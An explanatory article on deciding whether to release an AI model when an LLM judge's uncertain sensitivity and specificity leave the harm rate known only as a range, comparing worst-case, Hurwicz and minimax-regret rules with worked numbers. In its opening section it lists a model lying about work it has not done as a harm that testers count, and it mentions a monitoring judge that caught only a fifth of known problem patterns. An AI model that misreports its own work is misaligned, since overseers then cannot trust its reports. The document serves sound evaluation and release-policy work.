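# Deciding whether to release an AI model when its harm rate is known only as a range

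## Harm rates, release thresholds and where the range comes from

Before a company releases a new AI model to the public, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough. One number it can use is the model's harm rate, which is the number of harmful conversations per 100,000. Tests differ in what they count as harmful. A tester might count conversations in which the model explains how to build a weapon, encourages a user to self-harm, or lies about work it has not done. The company compares the harm rate with a release threshold, T, and should not release the model if the rate is above T.

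A company that knew its model's exact harm rate could simply compare it with the threshold T, but companies rarely know it. Reading a million conversations by hand costs too much, so developers use another language model, called a judge, to label each conversation harmful or harmless. Judges miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones, and often nobody knows exactly how often they make either error. The company then has only a range of harm rates, from a lowest value L to a highest value U, that fit the data and its assumptions about the judge. The decision is easy unless T lies inside this range, in which case the data do not settle it and the company needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which can lead to opposite decisions on the same numbers.

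### From flagged conversations to harmful ones

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it labels harmless. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.75 misses one in four harmful conversations, and a judge with a specificity of 0.9975 wrongly labels 25 of every 10,000 harmless conversations harmful.

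The flagged rate, meaning the share of all conversations that the judge labels harmful, therefore mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula. It comes from Rogan and Gladen's paper on medical screening, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the judge's chance of flagging a harmful conversation minus its chance of flagging a harmless one. If the judge guesses at random, J is zero and the formula is undefined.

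*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language-model judges. People and the judge both label a small calibration set, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The formula then uses these estimates to correct the judge's count on a much larger test set. (In the paper, a positive label means "correct" rather than "harmful" as it does here, which only swaps sensitivity and specificity.) In the paper's simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw count almost never did.

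Prediction-powered inference, an alternative to Rogan-Gladen, measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has the smaller variance in large samples. But it needs calibration data from the same population as the test data, and Lee and colleagues showed that it gives wrong estimates when the two sets contain different shares of positives. The shares nearly always differ for rare harms, because anyone calibrating a judge on something that happens a few times in a thousand will add extra harmful examples to the calibration set. That is a good reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen here.

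The formula gives a negative estimate when the flagged rate is smaller than the false-alarm rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer review, GPT-5.4 sorted pairs of review items into similar and not similar. It got 61 of 70 similar pairs right and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 0.968 and so a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers had to set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below that. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions found only about a fifth of the known problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. When nothing is flagged, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

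### The running example

Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of a new model's conversations. The judge's sensitivity is somewhere between 0.60 and 0.90, and its specificity is between 0.996 and 0.999.

A higher specificity means fewer false alarms among the 500 flags, so the estimated harm rate goes up. A higher sensitivity means fewer missed harms, so the estimate goes down. The lowest harm rate thus pairs the lowest specificity with the highest sensitivity, and the highest harm rate pairs them the other way round:

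L = (0.005 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.896 ≈ 0.00112, or about 112 per 100,000

U = (0.005 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.004 / 0.599 ≈ 0.00668, or about 668 per 100,000

At the bottom of the range, about 400 of the 500 flags are false alarms, and the other 100 correctly identify 90% of the 112 harmful conversations. At the top, about 100 flags are false alarms, and the other 400 correctly identify 60% of the 668 harmful conversations.

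A developer who wants one number might take the middle of each accuracy interval, 0.75 and 0.9975. That gives 0.0025 / 0.7475, or about 334 per 100,000. (The middle of the range itself is 390. The two differ because the formula is not linear in the accuracies.)

If T is 450, the judge's raw count of 500 is above it and the corrected single estimate of 334 is below it. The range runs from a quarter of T to about one and a half times T. A company would withhold the model if it skipped the correction, but would release it if it made the correction and looked only at the single estimate.

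Most of the range's width comes from specificity, even though its interval is much narrower than sensitivity's. Raising specificity from 0.996 to 0.999, with sensitivity fixed at 0.90, raises the estimated harm rate from 112 to 445, while lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60, with specificity fixed at 0.996, raises it only to 168. If specificity could be as low as 0.995, L would be zero, because every flag could then be a false alarm.

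*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a classifier to find documented pregnancies in police crash reports, had this problem at a rate near one case in a thousand. When cases are that rare, uncertainty about specificity outweighs all other uncertainty. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that a first-stage search had already selected, 78% of which were true cases. An AI developer could filter conversations in the same way, but would then have to estimate how many harmful ones the filter misses.

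### Why more conversations do not narrow the range

A confidence interval reflects sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In the running example, with the accuracies fixed at their middle values, the 95% confidence interval is about 334 ± 58 for 100,000 conversations, ± 18 for a million and ± 2 for a hundred million. The range from 112 to 668 doesn't narrow, because it comes from uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, and running the same judge over more conversations doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

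Econometricians call a quantity like this partially identified. In *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Imbens and Manski (2004) showed how to account for sampling error in such a range by moving each end slightly outward. As the sample grows, this added margin shrinks toward zero, but the range remains. The running example omits the margin, as if the sample were very large.

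The company can measure the judge's accuracy more precisely, up to a point. Some of the uncertainty about accuracy is sampling error, which shrinks as people label more calibration examples. By the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval for specificity as narrow as 0.996 to 0.999 requires human labels on about 4,300 harmless conversations, which is a lot to read but not impossible.

Extra labels of this sort cannot fix a calibration set that does not match the model being tested. Lee and colleagues' correction is valid only if the judge treats harmful and harmless items the same way in both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked whether a judge is equally accurate on different models' answers, using exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by the model Qwen 2.5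 but only 0.09, which is close to guessing, for answers by Gemma 3. A second judge scored 0.53 and 0.18. On mathematics, the second judge was about equally good on both models, at 0.67 and 0.64. Where the accuracies differed, sharing one calibration between the two models could even reverse the result, as in one comparison that came out confidently negative when the true difference was positive. These judges were marking answers right or wrong, not spotting harm, so the figures do not carry over to harm detection. But a company that calibrated its judge on last year's model and now uses it on a new one is relying on the same assumption that failed on the biology questions.

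Human labels contain errors too. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) covers the same problem in medicine, where researchers measure a new test against an older test that is itself sometimes wrong. The new test's sensitivity and specificity are then known only within bounds, however many patients take part, and so is the estimated prevalence of the disease. The paper also shows that the data can link sensitivity and specificity, and that ignoring this link makes the final range wider than necessary. The running example allows every combination of the two, so its range of 112 to 668 may be somewhat too wide. The range may also be no wider than necessary, because a judge that flags some kinds of conversation more readily, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, could have exactly the two extreme combinations that produce L and U.

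The developer still has to choose the accuracy intervals, and that choice matters as much as the arithmetic. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) argue for starting from assumptions weak enough to be credible and reporting every value consistent with them and the data. Early in the pandemic, this approach put the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1% and 51.7%, mostly because so few people there had been tested.

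Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, agrees with Manski and Molinari's approach but objects to the quantity they bounded. They assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. That share depends on how common the disease is, so the assumption ruled out low infection rates among the people tested, and no data could have brought the upper bound on prevalence below 40%. Stoye instead bounds sensitivity, between 0.70 and 0.95. Similarly, assuming that at least 1% of the conversations an AI judge leaves unflagged are harmful puts the harm rate near 1,000 per 100,000 or higher before anyone looks at the flags. The running example uses bounds on sensitivity and specificity because they avoid this problem.

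Narrow intervals for the judge's accuracy produce a narrow range of harm rates, but they may exclude the true accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off using a method that confines the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates to intervals, then picks the single failure rate that best fits the data. Loose intervals barely improve the estimate, while tight ones reduce its variance but bias it if the true accuracy lies outside them. The paper's default is a 75% interval, which is reasonable for minimizing average error. It would be a poor choice for building a range meant to contain every plausible harm rate, because each interval has a one-in-four chance of missing the true accuracy.

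### What a wrong release costs

To compare decision rules one needs a measure of loss. The one used here takes a single harmful conversation as its unit. Suppose the benefits of 100,000 conversations with the new model are worth putting up with T harmful ones. Then, per 100,000 conversations,

loss from releasing rather than withholding = harm rate − T

A negative loss is a gain. When the harm rate equals T, the benefits of release equal its harms, so T is the break-even rate. In the running example, releasing the model gains 338 units if the true harm rate is 112 and loses 218 if it is 668. This calculation is crude because it treats all harmful conversations as equally bad. A developer worried about rare catastrophes would have to weight them more heavily.

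Doctors have used thresholds of this sort for decades. If a treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it hurts a healthy one, treating does more good than harm on average when the chance of disease is above one in ten, assuming the doctor has no further test to order. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment if the chance of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test if it is between them.

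A limit in a company policy or a regulation is often a risk threshold, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. They point out that whoever sets such a limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. The limit may therefore already include some caution about uncertainty. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced AI models, companies must apply a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weaknesses in the risk assessment.

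Whether a threshold already includes a safety margin can change the decision. Suppose the break-even rate is 450 and a cautious company sets its policy threshold at 300 to allow for errors by the judge. If it also requires the top of the range to be below 300, it counts the same uncertainty twice. A model with a true harm rate of 350 would breach the policy even though it does more good than harm, by 100 units per 100,000 conversations. In the running example, T is the break-even rate and includes no margin, so all the caution has to come from the decision rule.

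How much the rule matters depends on where the range lies relative to T. The same range of 112 to 668 gives all three cases if the threshold moves:

| Threshold T | Position of the range | Loss from releasing, per 100,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | wholly below T | −588 to −32 | release |
| 100 | wholly above T | +12 to +568 | withhold |
| 450 | across T | −338 to +218 | depends on the rule |

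When T is 700, releasing is better than withholding at every harm rate in the range, so the choice doesn't depend on which rate is true or how likely each one is. When T is 100, withholding is better at every rate in the range. The decision rules can disagree only when the range includes rates on both sides of T. In that case, the worst-case rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice at each harm rate and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Bayesian expected loss weights each harm rate by its probability and picks the option with the lowest average loss.

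## Theory of the worst-case rule: deciding by the top of the range

The worst-case rule compares options only by their largest possible loss. In the running example, with T at 450, releasing the model can lose up to 218 units per 100,000 conversations and withholding it loses nothing, so a company following the rule withholds the model. As long as withholding counts as zero, the company only needs to check whether U, here 668, is below T.

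Releasing the model to only some users does not change this. With a tenth of users on the new model, the largest possible loss falls from 218 units to about 22, which is still more than zero. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows more generally that if the same state of the world is worst for both options, splitting people between them is almost never best under this rule.

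The statistician Abraham Wald, who had come to the United States from Austria as a refugee in 1938, developed the rule in papers such as *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). Wald applied it to whole procedures. As Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, the decision-maker settles before seeing any data what to do after every possible test result. Each such procedure has an average loss at each possible harm rate, and Wald's rule picks the procedure whose highest average loss is lowest:

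choose the procedure d that minimizes the maximum, over all harm rates h, of the expected loss of d at h

*Super-Nash Performance* (2019) describes the worst-case rule as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who wants the decision-maker to lose as much as possible. The rule is appealing because it needs no probabilities. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, points out that a probability distribution over the possible states is a form of knowledge that decision-makers often lack. Without one, they can reasonably look for a choice that works acceptably whatever the true harm rate is.

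### The rule as a hypothesis test

Any data-based choice between two options can be written as a hypothesis test, and AI researchers have built one for decisions like this. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the hypothesis that a model's failure rate is at or above some limit, and certify the model only if the data reject it. Testers see only how often the judge flags the model, so they first convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the flag rate:

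flag-rate limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × T

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The result is the flag rate that the judge would produce on a model sitting exactly at the threshold. In the running example it depends heavily on which accuracies the company plugs in:

| Accuracies used | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flag-rate limit | Observed 0.50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
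| Least favorable | 0.60 | 0.10% | 0.37% | fails |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.25% | 0.59% | passes |
| Most favorable | 0.90 | 0.40% | 0.80% | passes |

The least favorable pair of accuracies gave the top of the range, so requiring a flag rate below 0.37% is the same as requiring the top of the range to be below 450. The first row of the table is therefore the worst-case rule expressed as a limit on the flag rate.

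Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's accuracy from a small set of human labels instead of using the least favorable accuracies. They compute the flag-rate limit from those estimates, then lower it by a margin that covers sampling error in both datasets. If the accuracy intervals in the running example came from sampling error alone, their widths would correspond to human labels on about 32 harmful and 4,300 harmless conversations. With those labels, a million judged conversations and a 5% significance level, the margin is about 0.14 percentage points, the limit is 0.45%, and the model fails. With ten times as many human labels and the same estimates, the limit rises to 0.54% and the model passes.

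Under the worst-case rule, those extra labels help only if they narrow the accuracy intervals, and they cannot do that when the calibration set does not match the new model. In that case the margin in *Noisy but Valid* is too small, because it covers only sampling error.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying a model whose harm rate is at or above the limit is at most the chosen significance level plus error terms that shrink as the samples grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, which slightly overstates the result because the error terms are not zero in any finite sample. They also warn that their normal approximation can be poor when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare. This warning applies here because harmful conversations are rare.

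In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%, the rate of wrong certifications stayed near or below the 5% target over 1,000 trials per setting. Results were similar when small language models classified two sets of toxic or hateful comments, and on safety labels for Alpaca-7B's answers. The test certified more of the acceptable models than a test using human labels alone when the judge was good, but fewer when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better, and no method matched a test given the judge's exact accuracy. The simulated failure rates ran from 1% to 50%, so these experiments are weak evidence about harms that occur a few times in a thousand.

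One reported failure shows what using the least favorable accuracies protects against. The test certified a classifier that was wrong on 41% of tweets, although the limit was 30%. In a calibration sample of 25 tweets, the judge happened to raise false alarms on 53% of the correctly classified ones, which put the flag-rate limit at 67%, or about 46% after the margin. The observed flag rate was 45%, so the classifier passed. Another sample from the same data put the false-alarm rate at 16% and the sensitivity at 83%, which gives a flag-rate limit of 36% before any margin, so the classifier would have failed.

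A test of this kind also puts the burden of proof on one side, as medicine has long done. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the usual practice in clinical trials, where the standard treatment stays in use unless the data reject the hypothesis that the new one is no different. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticizes such tests for treating the two kinds of error unequally and ignoring how serious each error is. Releasing a model with a true harm rate of 451 causes a loss of 1 unit per 100,000 conversations, and releasing one with a rate of 1,450 causes a loss of 1,000, but the test allows the same 5% chance of either.

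### Why the full rule can ignore the data

A more basic objection to Wald's rule is that it can recommend keeping the status quo regardless of the data when it is applied to every state that seemed possible before any data came in. The objection goes back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, and Manski showed in 2004 that it holds for tests of an innovation against a status quo whose results are known. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) prove a more general version in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*.

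The theorem's main condition is that the status quo's worst possible outcome can occur in a state where keeping the status quo is the right choice. If that holds, always keeping the status quo, regardless of the data, is optimal under the worst-case rule.

The proof starts with the states where the status quo is at least as good as the new policy. No procedure can beat the status quo in those states, so none can guarantee more than the status quo's worst outcome there. By the condition, this equals the status quo's worst outcome overall, which a decision-maker can guarantee by always keeping the status quo.

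The condition holds in the running example because withholding gives zero loss at every harm rate. A company that tests a million conversations and releases the model after a good result has a tiny chance of releasing a bad model by luck, so its worst average loss is slightly above zero. By Wald's standard, it does worse than a company that runs no tests and releases nothing, whose worst average loss is exactly zero.

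The test in *Noisy but Valid* avoids this only because it tolerates a 5% chance of wrong certification. As that chance is lowered toward zero, the margin grows without limit, until no flag rate is low enough to pass. This tolerance lets the data affect the decision, but it does not come from worst-case reasoning.

The range rule at the start of this section avoids part of the problem differently, by taking the worst case only over harm rates consistent with the data. If the judge had flagged 0.30% of conversations instead of 0.50%, the range would run from 0 to 334 and releasing would gain at least 116 units, so a decision-maker following the rule would release the model. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* shows that, under the worst-case rule, learning the distribution of the data never lowers the outcome that the decision-maker can guarantee. In this example, it raises the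 guarantee from 0 to 116 units if 0.30% of conversations are flagged and leaves it at 0 if 0.50% are.

This works only if the sample is large enough to treat the flag rate as known, which is reasonable for a million conversations. It also depends on the judge. Suppose a new model is perfectly harmless and the judge's true specificity is 0.996, the low end of its interval. The judge will wrongly flag 0.40% of the model's conversations. The company can't tell that these are all false alarms, so it computes 501 as the top of the range and withholds the model. With that judge, no model could pass, so the company would always keep the status quo, as in the theorem.

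*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) criticizes the rule for its extreme pessimism in every situation, regardless of the evidence about which values are plausible. This criticism also applies within a narrowed range. If the range ran from 0 to 451, the rule would still require withholding the model, giving up a possible gain of 450 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Good evidence that the true rate was near zero would not change the decision unless it ruled out 451.

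### Whether withholding is safe

All of these results give withholding a loss of zero, and the rule's decision depends on that choice. Suppose the company counts releasing as zero and measures what it loses by withholding. That loss runs from −218, when the harm rate is 668, to +338, when it is 112. The largest possible loss is now 338 for withholding and 0 for releasing, so under the same rule the company releases the model, even though the difference in loss between the two options is unchanged at every harm rate.

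A good reason to prefer the first version, which gives withholding a fixed value, is that an unreleased model harms nobody, so the outcome of withholding it does not depend on its harm rate. But this justifies a fixed value only if nothing else about withholding is uncertain. Users keep using an older model, and the harm from that is often uncertain too.

Suppose the company's current model has benefits worth 300 harmful conversations per 100,000, against 450 for the new one, and the judge flags 0.60% of its conversations. With the same accuracy intervals, its harm rate is between 223 and 835. Losses are now measured against offering no model at all:

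| Option | Harm rate | Benefits | Loss per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the new model | 112 to 668 | 450 | −338 to +218 |
| Keep the current model | 223 to 835 | 300 | −77 to +535 |
| Offer neither | none | none | 0 |

Of the first two options, the rule now favors releasing the new model, because its worst-case loss is 218, compared with 535 for keeping the current model. The status-quo theorem does not apply either, because its condition fails. The loss from keeping the current model can reach 535, but it is at most 218 wherever keeping that model is the better choice, because the new model's loss never exceeds 218.

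The company might not need a decision rule here. If the judge is equally accurate on both models, the new model's harm rate is between 111 and 168 lower than the current one's for every combination of accuracies in the intervals. The new model is also more useful, so releasing it would then be better in every case. But a company would first have to check that the judge is equally accurate on both models, because in Fiedler's biology results the same judge was far less accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

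The third option, offering neither model, has a largest loss of zero, so a company that applied the rule consistently would also withdraw its current model. But its users might then switch to a competitor's model whose harm rate the company has not measured, in which case the largest loss would not be zero. The rule does not help if every option could be arbitrarily bad. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that every procedure is then typically optimal under the rule.

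A company that wants to use the worst-case rule should also estimate the harm rate of whatever people will use if it withholds the model. The same judge can usually do this with little extra work.

### Thresholds that already contain a margin

A company allows for the same uncertainty twice if it compares the top of the range with a threshold that already includes a safety margin. The same problem arises with limits on drugs and physical measurements.

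Suppose the break-even rate is 450 and the policy threshold is 300, as before, and the judge flags 0.35% of a model's conversations. The middle accuracies give a single estimate of 134, and the range runs from 0 to 417. The model passes if the company compares the single estimate with 300 or the top of the range with 450. It fails only if the company compares the top of the range with 300.

The combined standard is much stricter than it looks from either number alone. A model passes only if the judge flags less than 0.28% of its conversations. If the judge's true accuracies are in the middle of their ranges, that requires a true harm rate below about 40 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the break-even rate. Using the top of the range with the break-even threshold would require a rate below about 160 per 100,000, which is already strict. A company could have good reasons to want the limit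 of 40, but it should choose that limit deliberately. To avoid setting it by accident, the company can write down what its threshold allows for, and leave the judge's errors out of the threshold if the decision rule already covers them.

### When so much caution is justified

The argument for the worst-case rule is strongest when the company cannot undo a wrong release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when harms appear, which limits the damage to the harm done before then. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the company can't get the copies back.

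When the possible harm is catastrophic, averaging over the range would require probabilities for events with little or no track record, and a small change in those probabilities could reverse the decision. The worst-case rule works without those probabilities, but it still needs a figure for the top of the range, which is hard to defend when nobody has seen the event.

The rule is also easier to defend when the people at risk are not the people who benefit. The break-even rate weighs users' benefits against harm to anyone, including victims of fraud or violence who never agreed to the release. These victims could reasonably object to a gamble that is favorable on average only because other people's gains are counted. But withholding the model can also hurt people who had no say, such as patients who would have got useful medical advice from it, and this weakens the argument.

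A more practical argument for the rule is that it gives a developer that wants to release a reason to find out how accurate its judge is. If better calibration showed that specificity is at most 0.998 and sensitivity at least 0.70, the top of the range would fall from 668 to 430 and the rule would allow release. But a developer that sets its own accuracy intervals can get the same result by assuming narrower ones, so the incentive works only if someone else checks the intervals.

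### Hurwicz's compromise

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less extreme rule in the early 1950s. It takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. With weight w on the worst case, the score for releasing in the running example is

w × 218 − (1 − w) × 338

and the company releases if the score is below zero, the score for withholding. That happens when w is below about 0.61. A weight of 1 gives back the worst-case rule, and equal weights give −60, so the company releases.

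The data don't determine what w should be. A company would release this model at a weight of 0.60 but withhold it at 0.62. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that the weight doesn't have to be fixed and could change with the best and worst values, or with the gap between them.

Hurwicz also worked on characterizing all rules that use only the best and worst outcomes, and this work appeared later in Arrow and Hurwicz's *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online edition, 2011). It assumes complete ignorance about which state is true, but a company that has calibrated its judge usually knows more. If its labels suggest that accuracies near the middle of the intervals are more likely than the extremes, Hurwicz's rule cannot use this information. A company could choose a lower w because it thinks the top of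 the range is unlikely, but it would then be using w as a probability and should have to justify it as one.

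## Theory of minimax regret: limiting the cost of the wrong choice

Hurwicz's rule scores each option by its own best and worst outcomes, whereas minimax regret compares the options with each other at every possible harm rate. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result available at the true harm rate. In the running example, if the true rate is 112, releasing the model is best and gains 338 units per 100,000 conversations, so withholding it has a regret of 338 and releasing it has a regret of zero. If the true rate is 668, withholding is best, and releasing has a regret of 218.

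Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). He had assumed that this was what Wald meant until Wald said otherwise. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) preferred to call the quantity "loss", because "regret" sounded emotional and suggested that people always find out what they missed. A company that withholds a model usually never finds out what would have happened if it had released it. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, interprets the largest regret more concretely as the most a policymaker could owe after promising to compensate everyone for a wrong decision. A company deciding whether to release a model would owe that money either to the people harmed by a bad model or to the users who went without a good one.

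### From regret to a decision

At a harm rate h, releasing has a regret of h − T if h is above T and zero otherwise. Withholding has a regret of T − h if h is below T and zero otherwise. Over the whole range, the largest values are

largest regret from releasing = U − T = 668 − 450 = 218

largest regret from withholding = T − L = 450 − 112 = 338

A company that must release to everyone or to no one picks the smaller figure, so it releases when U − T is less than T − L. Rearranging gives

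release if (L + U) / 2 < T

The midpoint of the range is 390, which is below 450, so the company releases the model. Under the worst-case rule it would have withheld the model, because that rule uses only U when withholding counts as zero. The minimax regret decision also doesn't depend on which option counts as zero. Regret is the difference in value between two options at the same harm rate, and changing the baseline shifts both values by the same amount.

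Savage used a ladder that might be defective to show why the difference between the two rules matters. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under the worst-case rule, the owner throws the old ladder away whatever a test shows, just as the company in the status-quo theorem never releases its model. The regret is 9 for using a defective ladder and 2 for discarding a sound one. Suppose a free test is wrong one time in twenty. An owner who follows it has an average regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.10 if it is sound, compared with a regret of up to 2 for always throwing the ladder away. Under minimax regret, the owner therefore follows the test.

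### Releasing to some of the users

A company that serves a model from its own computers can give it to a fraction f of users. If benefits and harms both shrink in proportion, the regret is f × (h − T) when the harm rate is above T, because that share of users should not have had the model. When the rate is below T, the regret is (1 − f) × (T − h), because the remaining users should have had it. Raising f makes the largest value of one regret bigger and the largest value of the other smaller, so the best fraction makes the two equal:

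f × (U − T) = (1 − f) × (T − L)

f = (T − L) / (U − L)

In the running example this is 338 / 556, or about 61%. The largest regret is then about 132, compared with 218 for a full release and 338 for withholding.

| Share of users with the model | Regret if the harm rate is 112 | Regret if the harm rate is 668 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 338 | 0 | 338 |
| 25% | 254 | 54 | 254 |
| 50% | 169 | 109 | 169 |
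| 61% | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 75% | 85 | 163 | 163 |
| 100% | 0 | 218 | 218 |

Manski (2025) explains a more general version of this formula in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, for a planner who divides similar patients between two treatments. Manski compares dividing the patients to spreading money over several investments. Giving everyone the same treatment avoids one kind of mistake completely but risks making the other kind for every patient.

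One of Manski's applications has the same structure as the release decision. Cancer-drug trials often compare no drug with the highest tolerable dose, so the doses in between go untested. If both benefits and side effects rise with the dose, the trial still gives a range for how well a middle dose would work. When the full dose beats no drug, the planner gives the middle dose to a share of patients. That share is the most by which the middle dose could outperform the full dose, divided by the width of the middle dose's range. The full dose corresponds to withholding the model, because the planner knows its value.

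The fraction depends on where T lies within the range, not on the range's width. A range from 449 to 451 gives 50%, and so does a range from 0 to 900. The width does affect the largest regret, which is f × (1 − f) × (U − L), or 0.5 units for the narrow range and 225 for the wide one. With the narrow range, a company that finds partial release inconvenient would lose almost nothing by skipping it.

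Weighting gains and losses in proportion to their size is also an assumption. Manski shows that some partial allocation remains optimal for any continuous, increasing measure of welfare, as long as the range includes values on both sides of the break-even point, but the fraction depends on the measure. Suppose total welfare without the new model is 1,000 units and the company cares about the logarithm of the total, so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Manski's formula for that case lowers the fraction from 61% to about 54%.

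The company could also treat 61% as a probability and draw lots over whether to release the model to everyone. The largest average regret is again 132, but the regret from any one draw could be 218 or 338. In Savage's simplest illustration, a person is offered an even bet on an event and is unwilling to assign it a probability, so they follow the rule by tossing a coin to decide whether to accept. Few boards would want to explain a bad result that came from a random draw, which is a practical reason to split users instead.

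### Adding sampling error

The calculation so far treats L and U as known, but with a finite sample the company can only estimate them. It therefore has to choose a rule that assigns a decision to each possible sample, as in Wald's theory, and compare rules by their average regret over all the samples it might have drawn.

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, solved this problem for an experiment whose results may not carry over fully to the people the policy would affect. The true benefit of a new policy lies within some distance k of a quantity that the experiment estimates, so the range for the benefit has half-width k. The estimate has normally distributed sampling error, whose typical size is the standard error, σ.

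If k is below √(π/2) × σ, or about 1.25 standard errors, a simple cutoff is optimal, which means adopting the policy for everyone if the estimate is favorable and for no one otherwise. If k is larger, it is optimal to adopt the policy partially.

The figure of 1.25 comes from the way a cutoff fails. Let m be the true center of the range, measured so that positive values favor the policy. The benefit could be as high as m + k, and the chance that sampling error makes the estimate unfavorable is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The average regret is then

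(m + k) × Φ(−m/σ)

which equals k/2 when m is zero. Moving m slightly below zero reduces the possible benefit but raises the chance of rejecting the policy. If k is less than 1.25σ, the lost benefit matters more, so the regret falls. If k is greater than 1.25σ, the higher chance of rejection matters more, and the regret rises above k/2. The evidence then leans slightly against a policy that could still be very good, and a company using a cutoff rejects it nearly every time. With partial adoption, the largest average regret stays at k/2.

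The running example is far beyond this point. Its half-width is 278, and with a million judged conversations the standard error is about 9, so k is roughly 30 standard errors. (This treats the half-width as fixed, although it grows with the flag rate.) A cutoff at the midpoint has a largest average regret of about 254, compared with 139 for the best partial rule. A cutoff would be optimal only with fewer than about 1,800 judged conversations.

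Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extended Stoye's result to multiple measurements and a much wider set of assumptions. The optimal decision uses a weighted sum of the data. The weights generally differ from those that give the most accurate estimate, because they put more emphasis on avoiding bias and less on reducing random error. Yata applied the method to a program in Burkina Faso that had ranked 293 villages by score and built schools in 132 of them, asking whether it should also build in the top fifth of the remaining villages. The optimal decision was not to build, under a plausible range of assumptions about how quickly the effects change with a village's score.

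In the running example of Montiel Olea and colleagues, a government is considering a policy already tried in other countries. It assumes that the policy's effects in any two countries differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference in their background characteristics. The half-width of the range is the largest difference this allows between the government's own country and the most similar other country. When the half-width is below 1.25 standard errors of the estimate from that most similar country, the only optimal rule is a cutoff on a weighted sum of the estimates, which can give weight to several countries. When the half-width is above that level, there are infinitely many optimal rules, and none is a cutoff of this kind.

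In the paper's numerical illustration, the half-width is 18.75 and the standard error is 3.9, a ratio of nearly 5. At that ratio, the optimal rules it describes use only the most similar country's estimate. They ignore another country that is almost as similar, at a distance of 7.9 rather than 7.5, and has a standard error of only 2.4, because its data cannot lower the largest regret, which is all that the criterion measures.

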